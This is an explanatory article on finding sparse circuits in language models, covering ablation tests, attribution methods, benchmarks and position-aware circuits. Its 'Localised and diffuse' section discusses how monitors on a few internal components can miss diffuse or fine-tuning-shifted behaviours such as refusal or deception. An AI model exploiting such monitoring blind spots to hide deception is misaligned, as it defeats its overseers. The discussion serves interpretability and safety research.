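# Sparse circuits in language models and what they can show about safety-relevant behaviour

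## What a sparse circuit is

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket in computer code or refusing a dangerous request. It is sparse if it makes up only a small share of the network. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's AI assistants. Researchers look for circuits partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety, because a behaviour that depends on a small, known part of a model should be easier to check than one that depends on the whole model.

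### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens: short strings of text, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers), and from then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The rest of the model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

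$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before the layer and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after it. Since layers only add, the vector at the end is the token's original vector plus everything that any component added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as central to the whole enterprise. One can split a sum into its terms, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

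The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can look back to, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron.

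After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a next-token logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, which stay the same once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a given text, so they change with the prompt.

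### Circuits and how to test them

Suppose a model has processed the Python code `print("hello` and must now predict the closing quotation mark. The closing mark must match the opening one, which is a double quote here but could have been a single quote. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this as one of their test tasks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. To get it right, a model has to detect which kind of mark opened the string and carry that information to the last position. A couple of neurons that respond to quotation marks could detect the kind of mark, and an attention head could carry the information forward.

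That is already a hypothesis about a circuit. The neurons and the head are its nodes, and the connections through which one node affects another are its edges. According to the hypothesis, the rest of the model is irrelevant to this task.

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value and measuring how the output changes. They disagree about which value to use, and zero is the simplest choice. Gao and colleagues use the component's average activation over a large body of text. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, uses the activation from a matched prompt with a different correct answer (here, the same code with a single quote). He objects to zero because it can put the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so a worse output may only reflect that unusual state rather than the component's importance.

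We can use ablation to test whether a circuit is faithful and whether it is necessary. To test faithfulness, we ablate everything except the neurons and the head. The circuit is faithful if the model still picks the right quotation mark. The circuit is necessary if the model can no longer pick the right one when we ablate only the neurons and the head.

A circuit can pass one of these and fail the other. Imagine that a second attention head carries the same information as the head in the hypothesis. The proposed circuit is then faithful, since it can do the job alone, but ablating it does little harm because the spare head still works. Or imagine someone who proposes just one neuron as the circuit. Ablating it ruins the behaviour, yet the neuron can't close a string without the attention head. (Some authors call a circuit faithful only when it passes both tests. It is clearer to keep them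 apart.)

Gao and colleagues ran both tests on the circuits in their specially trained models and got good results on each. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit in an ordinary model is rarely small, faithful and necessary all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

The size of a circuit also depends on its granularity, meaning what researchers count as a node. In Gao and colleagues' work, a node can be as small as a single neuron, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Senthil Kumar counts each attention head and each whole MLP as a node, which gives 2,041 possible edges in the small model GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. The same number of edges can therefore represent very different amounts of a model's computation in the two studies.

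### Five things called sparse

The word "sparse" causes a lot of confusion in this literature because people use it for five different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Weight sparsity means that most of a model's weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. About 1 in 4 activations in these models is still nonzero, so a fair share of the network is active on any given text. In mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, nearly all weights are nonzero, but most of the network is idle at any moment because each token is routed through only a few of many parallel MLPs.

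People also call a model's activations sparse when a few active features are enough to describe them. A feature is a direction or a learned unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable kind of input, such as French text or words of praise. To find features, researchers usually train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that describes the model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuits made of these features can still be large. Gao and colleagues point to earlier work by Samuel Marks and others in which such circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

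A circuit is sparse when it has few edges compared with the number it could have had. The model containing it doesn't need sparse weights. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional chat model that was not trained to be sparse. They found that 699 of 260,956 candidate edges, or 0.27%, were enough to rebuild an internal signal that drives refusal.

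Attention can also be made sparse, so that information passes between fewer pairs of tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained two finished models with a penalty on every link through which a head passes information from one position to another. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of these attention edges and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, while their prediction loss rose only slightly (from 3.48 to about 3.50, and from 2.25 to about 2.29). The penalty doesn't push weights towards zero, so the resulting model can have very sparse attention but dense weight matrices. An attention edge joins two positions in a text, whereas a circuit edge joins two components of the model. Draye and colleagues still found that circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges in the retrained models.

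Finally, attribution can be concentrated. Attribution is an estimate of how much each component contributed to an output, usually computed from gradients, and it is concentrated when a few components account for most of the total. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively by changing their weights, reports that attribution for refusal falls most heavily on the matrices through which MLPs write to the residual stream. It describes the result as a sparse subnetwork. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this subnetwork consists of 25,395 of 126,976 channels for each category of harmful request, or 20%, because the method is set to keep the top 20%.

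The overlap between categories is more informative. On average, two of the five categories share 57% of the channels selected for either one, compared with about 11% for two random selections of the same size. This is decent evidence that the model uses largely the same components to refuse different kinds of request, but weak evidence that those components are few.

The concentration of a behaviour's attribution can also change independently of circuit size. Senthil Kumar cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, spreads a behaviour's attribution over more of the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this with every edge of the model active, so their result doesn't show whether a small circuit could still produce the behaviour by itself.

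### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection. These neurons are called polysemantic, and they make it hard to build circuits by working out what each neuron responds to.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be *nearly* at right angles, and a model can use those if it tolerates some interference between features. For example, a model with two neurons can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane whose axes are the neurons' activations. However the arrows are turned, each axis is at right angles to at most one of them, so each neuron responds to at least two features, even though the three features are distinct.

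Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

A neuron that takes part in refusal may also take part in several unrelated computations. Its activity is then an unreliable sign of refusal, and ablating it disrupts those other computations. Some researchers respond by using features rather than neurons as the nodes of a circuit. Gao and colleagues instead change how the model is trained, reasoning that a neuron with only a few connections cannot easily share the representation of a concept with many other neurons.

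### Localised and diffuse

If a model's refusals depended on only a dozen attention heads and neurons, its developer could examine those twelve components after every round of training and monitor them while the public uses the model. The same would hold for deception, where examining the model's internals is most useful because a model that deceives well shows few signs of it in its outputs. If the behaviour instead depended on many thousands of components, a monitor on twelve of them could show nothing unusual while the rest produced the behaviour.

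Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this goes wrong, in which a team reports finding no deception circuit after an analysis that covered 30% of the model's computation. The circuit may well be in the remaining 70%. They advise stating the coverage in the claim itself, for instance "no deception circuit among the edges with the top 10% of attribution scores". Researchers have also found a direction in the residual stream that turns refusal up or down, but Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that the model has no other way of representing refusal.

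A behaviour is localised if a small set of components accounts for it under a stated test, and diffuse if only a large set does. The refusal experiments of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu show how much this classification depends on the choice of test, granularity and threshold.

A circuit's size depends partly on the test it has to pass, so refusal has no single circuit size. The 699 edges mentioned above rebuild the refusal signal at layer 15, part of the way through the model, almost completely (about 99% faithfulness) after the experimenters have removed it. The smallest connected circuit they found that runs from the input all the way to the model's tendency to refuse, with faithfulness comparable to that of their other circuits, had 21,605 edges, about thirty times as many for the same behaviour in the same model.

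The threshold matters nearly as much. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the effect. Their two-stage refusal circuit joins a part that produces the refusal signal to a part that carries it to the output. It recovered 70.5% of the effect with 2,699 edges, 84.9% with 8,699 and 85.6% with 10,699. A 70% threshold would therefore require about a quarter as many edges as an 85% threshold.

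Senthil Kumar acknowledges that his edge counts leave out the computation inside each component. A circuit with a handful of edges may pass through an MLP with thousands of neurons, so a behaviour that is localised at the level of whole MLPs could be quite diffuse at the level of neurons.

The distinction is still not arbitrary. By the same 85% criterion, the smallest connected circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found for rebuilding a signal for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had 16,451 edges, compared with 699 for refusal. The two experiments disturbed the model in different ways, so the ratio is only rough, but such a large gap is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

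A finding that a behaviour is diffuse also applies only to the model studied, because the same behaviour can be localised in another version of that model. Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two-digit numbers, and it spread information about each token over all positions. A second model, trained with the penalty on attention edges, got the same sums right with a few clear links. Senthil Kumar retrained eight language models to perform four simple tasks through as few edges as possible. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the strongest existing search method found in the original models at comparable accuracy. This dependence on training is also a problem for monitoring. Ordinary fine-tuning can change which components carry a behaviour, so a monitor built on the old components may no longer track it.

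## Finding a circuit in a trained model

Researchers still usually look for circuits in a trained model with its weights fixed, rather than retraining the model to shrink its circuits. They pick pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest and choose a number that measures the behaviour. They then score each component by its effect on that number, keep the components with the highest scores, and test whether those components can produce the behaviour on their own. The size of the circuit they find depends on their choices at every step.

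### One example from start to finish

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Kevin Wang and others introduced in 2023 along with a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". IOI is still the easiest way to see how the procedure works, though it is now somewhat dated. Even small models do it easily, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which set up a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, added two question-answering tasks because hardly anyone had studied them.

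We first need a corrupted version of each prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Nothing in the text now favours Mary over John, so the model gives the two names roughly equal probability. The rest of the prompt is the same, so a component with the same activation on both versions can't distinguish them.

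A template can produce thousands of such pairs, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they are much harder to construct for natural or multi-step behaviour. Most safety-relevant behaviour is of this kind.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $m$, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Other behaviours have no such obvious measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and checks that its measure tracks anchoring in the model's actual answers before looking for a circuit. Without that check, which is easy to skip, a search may find a valid circuit for the wrong behaviour.

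The next step is to score the edges, as the following section describes. The simplest rule is then to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The rule uses absolute values because some components push towards the wrong answer and are still part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search over the scored edges. They also deleted any node left with no incoming or no outgoing edges, since it can't pass anything on.

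Finally, we test the circuit. Write $m(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything except circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only $C$ ablated. Faithfulness and necessity are then

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad N(C)=\frac{m(M)-m(M\setminus C)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

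In an invented example, the full model's preference for "Mary" is 4.2, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.2. The circuit alone gives 3.4, so $F = (3.4-0.2)/(4.2-0.2) = 0.80$. Ablating only the circuit leaves a preference of 1.8, so $N = (4.2-1.8)/4.0 = 0.60$. The circuit alone can produce 80% of the 4.0 difference, and the rest of the model can still produce 40% without it. These shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some of the ability is duplicated.

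$F$ can also exceed 1, which means the circuit does better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. For example, if the circuit leaves out heads that favour "John", it may prefer "Mary" by 5.0, which gives $F = 1.2$.

### Four ways to score a component

**Activation patching** is the most direct. Run the model on the clean prompt, replace one component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, let the computation continue, and record how much $m$ changes. This measures a real effect, but it takes a separate forward pass (one run through the model) for every component. By Hanna and colleagues' count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring all of them on 1,000 prompt pairs takes over 32 million runs. (Senthil Kumar's figure of 2,041 rests on a different definition of an edge.)

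In 2023 Arthur Conmy and others automated the search with a method called ACDC. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), ACDC starts with the whole network, removes an edge whenever doing so keeps the measure within a set tolerance of its original value, and keeps the rest. It needs a forward pass for each edge it tests, so it is now mostly a reference point.

Patching also has a weakness that more computing power wouldn't fix. It tests components one at a time, but the effect of ablating two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if two attention heads can each do the same job, ablating either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant.

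**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** replaces the experiment with an estimate. A gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every component at once. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. In words, it is the size of the change multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all 32,491 edges for a prompt pair.

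The estimate is right only if the model responds linearly, which it usually doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of about 0.27 between the estimates and true patching effects on a Python docstring task, so the estimates explain only about a quarter of the variation. EAP still recovers known circuits better than ACDC does, because choosing edges only requires ranking the important ones near the top.

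The worst errors come from saturated gradients. Suppose $m$ rises by 3 for each unit of some activation until the activation reaches 1, and stays flat after that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching in the corrupted value lowers $m$ from 3 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of $(0-2)\times 0 = 0$.

**EAP-IG**, the integrated-gradients version that Hanna and colleagues introduced, deals with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

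$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_v m\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{K}(x-x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $K$ is the number of steps. In the example, we assume the activation rises evenly as we blend from corrupted to clean. With $K=5$, we compute the gradient at activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and get 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1.2, so the score is $-2\times1.2=-2.4$, which is fairly close to the true effect of $-3$ and gets closer with more steps.

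Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. Plain EAP can't use that measure, because both the divergence and its gradient are zero on the clean prompt.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. This seems to be because its estimates correlated better with the true patching effects (above 0.8 on every task) and the first 50 or so edges in its ranking overlapped more with the true top edges. However, its estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects.

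EAP-IG is still an approximation, and researchers keep finding new cases where it is inaccurate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the gradient calculation to account for self-repair in attention, where other positions compensate for an ablated one.

**Learned masks** turn the search into a training problem. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its normal activation and 0 substitutes the ablated one. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the original while using as few edges as possible. After training, the researchers round each number to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and others published in 2024, is the best-known early version for whole language models. According to Barez and colleagues, such methods usually find sparser circuits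 than patching or attribution. A plausible reason is that training optimizes all the numbers together, so it can keep one of two redundant heads and drop the other.

Training a mask takes thousands of steps and a good deal of tuning. Each mask also gives a circuit of only one size, so measuring how faithfulness changes with size means training several masks. Because a mask selects edges that do well on its training objective, an objective that rewards a large logit difference can produce a circuit whose logit difference is larger than the model's, as in the 5.0 example above.

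### What to put in place of an ablated activation

All four methods and the final test need a replacement value for ablated components. The options are again zero, an average, or the value from the paired prompt (counterfactual ablation).

The choice of ablation method affects which components have to be in the circuit. For example, an early MLP in the IOI model might mark which words are names, and later heads might rely on that mark. "John" and "Sally" are both names, so the mark is the same on both prompts. Counterfactual ablation therefore leaves it in place, and the MLP can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the mark and the later heads fail, so the MLP has to be included. With mean ablation, whether the MLP is needed depends on which texts are averaged, because an average over IOI sentences still contains the mark, while an average over general text mostly doesn't.

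A counterfactual circuit is often smaller because it explains a narrower part of the model's behaviour. It covers how the model chooses between Mary and John, given that it is already predicting a name. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task.

The choice of corrupted prompt also changes the faithfulness score. Suppose we had swapped the roles in the corrupted prompt, so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". The fully ablated model would then rank "John" above "Mary", with $m(\varnothing)$ at perhaps $-4.0$ instead of 0.2. Even if the circuit alone still gave 3.4, its faithfulness would rise from 0.80 to $7.4/8.2=0.90$.

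Mueller and colleagues measured how much the choice of ablation matters. They ran EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small and averaged the gap between $F$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes. The average gap was 0.03 when EAP used counterfactual ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. This difference overstates the advantage of counterfactual ablation, because they also used it to test every circuit, which favours circuits found the same way. But the result is good evidence that a circuit found with one kind of ablation may fail a test with another.

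### How sparse the circuits are

Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges and at least 85% faithfulness. Results varied widely between tasks and methods. On IOI, circuits from activation patching quickly passed 80% faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at around 60% when the methods used the logit difference. When the model had to match a verb to its subject ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, or 3% of the total. At 100 and 200 edges, deleting the dead ends left an empty circuit. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and little else in the circuit works without that edge.

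The hardest task was naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. EAP-IG with KL divergence needed 2,000 edges, about 6% of the total, to reach full faithfulness, and EAP's circuit of the same size reached only about half that. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the successful circuit may score higher partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. So even in a very small model, on tasks with one-word answers, finding a faithful circuit with under 2% of the edges is far from guaranteed.

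The nodes in these circuits are whole heads and MLPs. For smaller units, most researchers assumed that neurons were too tangled to use and turned to features from sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), using the same subject–verb task on Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, with 300 prompt pairs per template to find the circuit and 40 to test it. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and necessity. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

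Arora, Wu and colleagues credit two changes. The first was to treat the activations between the MLP's two matrices as neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The second change was a scoring method called RelP (relevance patching). For each prompt, RelP treats the attention weights and some other nonlinear parts of the model as constants. This makes the model linear enough to assign credit with one backward pass, instead of the ten needed by the integrated-gradients method it replaced. They used this simplified model only for scoring and tested the circuits on the original one. The neuron results also held up when they found the circuits without corrupted prompts, which is encouraging for studying behaviour that has no natural pair of original and corrupted prompts.

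The figure of 100 neurons includes only MLP neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each token position. The attention heads keep running but don't count towards the circuit's size. A behaviour can also depend on very few neurons but a great many connections between them. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

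A small circuit can be hard to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In their second experiment, the researchers gave the chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require an intermediate step (Dallas is in Texas) that the question doesn't mention. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers used descriptions of each neuron, written by a language model, to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

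They then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the "state" group, and the changes in the other five fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. One layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

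This is fairly strong evidence that the model works out the state internally and that individual neurons contribute to this, but weaker evidence that these 23 neurons are the circuit. The researchers chose them by hand because they had meaningful descriptions, manually set aside 12 others, and could pick whichever multiplier between −4 and 4 worked for each group.

### Which method works best

Until recently each new method came with its own tests. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares them on four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) in four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It scores a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

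$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \left|1-F(C_k)\right|dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so 0 is best. The gap of 0.03 for EAP above was a CMD score. Here are some others:

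| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

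EAP-IG did best overall. Activation patching did poorly on Qwen, even though it measures exact effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time may be misleading. They also built a model with a known IOI circuit to check the scores against. One variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81 at separating circuit edges from the rest, while activation patching scored 0.28, where 0.5 is chance.

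Neither measure is very informative about sparse circuits, though. Both give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the result. Hanna and colleagues' EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect. A shortfall that large over only the smallest 5% of sizes would add only 0.02 to CMD. A method can therefore score close to perfect even if its sparse circuits are unfaithful.

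The method now in the lead on the benchmark is Matryoshka attribution, or MAttr, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September. It learns a mask, but one that works for circuits of every size. Each component has a score, and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random budget of $k$ components.
2. Add the same constant to every score and squash the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that they sum to $k$.
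3. Run the model with each component's activation blended between its normal and counterfactual values in that proportion.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the output.

Because the budget keeps changing, a component gets a high score only if it is useful in small circuits as well as large ones. This produces a single ranking that yields nested circuits of any size, hence the name. The method has no separate penalty for open edges to tune. In the paper's main runs, training took 500 steps for circuits of whole heads and MLPs and 5,000 for edges. Training Edge Pruning-style masks at enough sizes for comparable coverage took about 50 times as much compute and still gave worse results.

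Arora, Acharya and colleagues report that MAttr achieved an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, MAttr beat the researchers' own tuned version of Edge Pruning on all twelve combinations of task and model.

A CPR of 5.6 is a clear win on that measure, but it is also suspiciously high, since a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, MAttr reached 10.59 on the validation set, so its circuits favoured the right name about ten times as strongly as the full model did, averaged over all sizes. Since the average of $F$ is 10.59, its average distance from 1 must be at least 9.59. These circuits are worse than random ones as explanations of how the full model chooses a name, but they do show which components most favour the right answer once everything opposing them is removed.

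Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, and they propose another measure, compactness. It measures how often a circuit scores the right answer above the counterfactual one, and it spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. For circuits of whole heads and MLPs, MAttr's compactness on the validation set was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for ten-step integrated gradients. For neurons and other fine-grained units, MAttr was either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind. A variant of MAttr that draws small budgets more often did better on compactness and worse on CPR.

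Their results also cast some doubt on RelP. Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported that it was the best attribution method on the benchmark. In the later paper, which has the same lead author, RelP had an average CPR of 0.72 on the validation set for circuits of whole heads and MLPs, while ten-step integrated gradients had 1.30. RelP may suit neurons better than larger components. For now, the safest way to claim that a behaviour has a sparse circuit is to find the circuit with two different methods and report its faithfulness at that size, rather than rely on a method's rank on the benchmark.

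## How circuits run across tokens

In most of the circuits described so far, an attention head is a single node, however long the prompt is. But a head runs at every token position, and it may do something important at only one of them. To understand a circuit, we also need to know which tokens it takes information from and where that information goes.

Since MLPs work on one position at a time, information can move between positions only through attention. Without attention, a model would have to predict the next word from the latest token alone.

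### Where a head looks and what it moves

At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

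Here $d$ is the length of the key vector, $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_O$ is a matrix that converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values and $W_O$ determine what information it copies from them. A head can therefore attend to a token because of one property and copy different information from it.

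Induction heads are the standard example. They continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 the string `AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZS, AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZ`, which should continue with S, because S followed Z the first time. If we treat each letter as one token, the usual explanation goes like this:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" looks one place back from every position and records what it finds. The residual stream at the S after the first Z now contains both "this is S" and "the previous token was Z".
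2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the last Z that matches keys containing "the previous token was Z". Only the S after the first Z has such a key.
3. The value at that position contains "S". The head copies it to the last position, where it raises the logit for S.

Suppose the matching position gets an attention score of 6 and the other 35 positions get 0. The match then receives $e^6/(e^6+35)$, or about 92%, of the attention. If we ablate the previous-token head, there is no match, every position gets about 3%, and the S gets no more attention than any other letter. The induction head depends on another head's output at a different token, so a list of the two heads without their positions would leave out most of the mechanism.

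### One circuit for all positions or one for each

Edge attribution patching, described in the previous section, scores each edge at each position, and researchers usually sum these scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this summing.

When an edge's scores are added up across token positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. If an edge scores +5 at "Mary" and −5 at the second "John", its total is zero and the search discards it, even though it matters at both names. Many small effects can also outweigh a large one. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 15 positions totals 7.5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 6 at one position and zero elsewhere. Adding up the scores also merges different roles, so a head that helps to identify a name at one token and copies it at another becomes a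 single node with a single score.

To see how common cancellation is, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task twice, once adding scores with their signs and once adding absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied the same ranking rule to different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5%, with 3.6% for the control. The disagreement was smaller for the top 10% of edges (about 12% in both comparisons), so it was largest among the edges that a sparse circuit is most likely to keep.

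Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds the edges that run between positions. A head at position $i$ has one edge for its own query, and one edge for the key and another for the value at each position it can look at. To score the key edge from position $j$, we replace $k_j$ with its value from the corrupted prompt, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient:

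$$\text{score}=(z^*_i-z_i)\cdot\nabla_{z_i} m,$$

where $z_i$ and $z^*_i$ are the head's outputs before and after the replacement. This calculation handles the head's own attention exactly and approximates only what happens downstream. It also separates looking from moving. A high score for a key edge means that position $j$ affects where the head looks, whereas a high score for a value edge means that the head moves something important from there.

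Counting edges separately at each token position makes the graph far larger. GPT-2 small's graph grows from 32,491 edges to about 593,000 on the indirect object prompts, and Llama-3-8B's has about 25.7 million on its version of those prompts. A circuit with 1% of the edges in one kind of graph is therefore not equivalent to a circuit with 1% in the other. When positions are counted separately, the total also depends on the length of the prompt.

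Prompts of different lengths also cause difficulty, because the seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into the same set of labelled spans, which they call a schema. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill a span called "subject". The score for a span is the sum of the scores for its tokens. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas, which worked best when they gave it the tokens that most affected the studied model's output.

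In one of their tasks, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. Without the extra information, Claude put all four digits of the first year in one span, and small circuits based on that schema were less faithful. With it, Claude separated "17" from "41", as the human-written schema did. The procedure still needed some supervision. In one run only 48.1% of the prompts received a valid division into spans, and the researchers kept the best of three runs. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers had to split the indirect object prompts into two sets by which name came first.

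Position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers with fewer edges than circuits that ignore position on all three tasks, and on the year task they were orders of magnitude smaller at similar faithfulness. Some of this saving comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position if it includes it at all. But this is also a flaw in the larger circuits, because they include edges at positions where they aren't needed.

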